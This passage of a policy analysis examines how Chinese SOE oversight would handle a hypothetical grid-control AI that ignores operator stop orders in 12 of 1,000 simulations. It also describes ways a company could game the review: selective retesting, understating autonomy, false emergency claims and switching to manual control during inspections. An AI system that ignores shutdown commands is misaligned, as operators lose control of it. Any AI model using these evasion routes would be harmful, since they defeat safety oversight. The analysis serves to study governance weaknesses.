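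The Party can also remove an SOE's leaders, as it showed in April 2026. According to notices from the Party's discipline authorities, the chairman and chief accountant of China Aviation Supplies, a central SOE, lost their posts over a drunken incident at Frankfurt airport. The chairman had pressed the crew to let the drunk chief accountant board, which delayed the flight by 68 minutes, and both men later lied to SASAC about it. The punishment was severe, but it came two years after the incident. The company's own discipline chief had learned of the incident within eight months and said nothing. This kind of direct control depends on someone reporting misconduct to the officials who can punish it.

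### A failed test before a national deadline

The following hypothetical case illustrates a real review procedure. A central state-owned enterprise builds an AI system to run part of the electricity grid, and a national plan requires it to be working by 31 December. On 1 November the company tests it in 1,000 simulated emergencies. In 12 of them, the system does not stop when an operator orders it to. Engineers need three months to fix the fault.

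Under routine enforcement, the generative AI rules do not apply because the company is not offering the system to the public. The ethics measures do apply, and a highly autonomous system that controls a power grid should need expert review. The company's committee has 30 days and the experts have another 30, so even an application with no problems could take until 31 December. An honest committee would reject the system because its operator cannot stop it and therefore does not control it.

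The committee's members probably work for the company or depend on it, and everyone knows the deadline. They could test again with fewer simulations. If the system fails 1.2 per cent of the time, it has about a 30 per cent chance of completing 100 simulations without a failure. If they run four such tests, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 76 per cent. The company could then submit only that result.

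The company could also avoid expert review by describing the system as less autonomous. Or it could claim that a threatened winter blackout is an emergency, in which case the committee would normally have 36 hours for its part of the review.

If the experts do see the failed tests, the national department has the rank, and the power under the rules, to stop the launch. But it would then have to explain why a national project was late, perhaps to the leaders who set the date. The record of SOEs and pollution suggests that it would be tempted to approve the system on condition that the company fixes the fault later. The company might then leave the fault unfixed, just as Daye broke its promise to upgrade its smelter.

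There is no known equivalent for AI of the central environmental inspections, so suppose the leadership creates one. A team led by someone of ministerial rank arrives in December. The ethics measures require developers to keep detailed logs, so the team can find all four attempts. It can also question the engineers one at a time. The company is most likely to be caught at this stage.

Guizhou received its environmental findings ten weeks after the inspectors left. With the same delay, this system would already be running the grid when the findings arrived. The company could also switch the system to manual control for the month of the visit and switch it back afterwards. A team could prevent both if it had the power to halt a launch on the spot, which the environmental teams do not have. The leadership would also have to want inspectors to tell it that the deadline it had set was unsafe.

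**Executive liability.** Suppose the manager gains 300,000 yuan in bonuses by launching on time and would lose 3 million if held liable for hiding the failures. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the failures come to light, and the owner punishes three such cases in ten, the expected cost is

0.20 × 0.30 × 3 million = 180,000 yuan.

Punishment may be even less likely when the violation helped meet a target. The April notices also describe a manager at China Telecom's Hebei branch who demanded large revenue increases from local offices, some of which faked their results. He received a Party warning, the lightest formal sanction, and appears from the notice to have kept his job.

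Sending every test result automatically to the national department would raise the chance of discovery to nearly 100 per cent and the expected cost of launching with the fault to about 900,000 yuan. The manager would then wait for the engineers to fix it. But if the owner also wanted the system running by 31 December, and punished only one case in 20, the expected cost would fall to 150,000 yuan and the manager would launch anyway.
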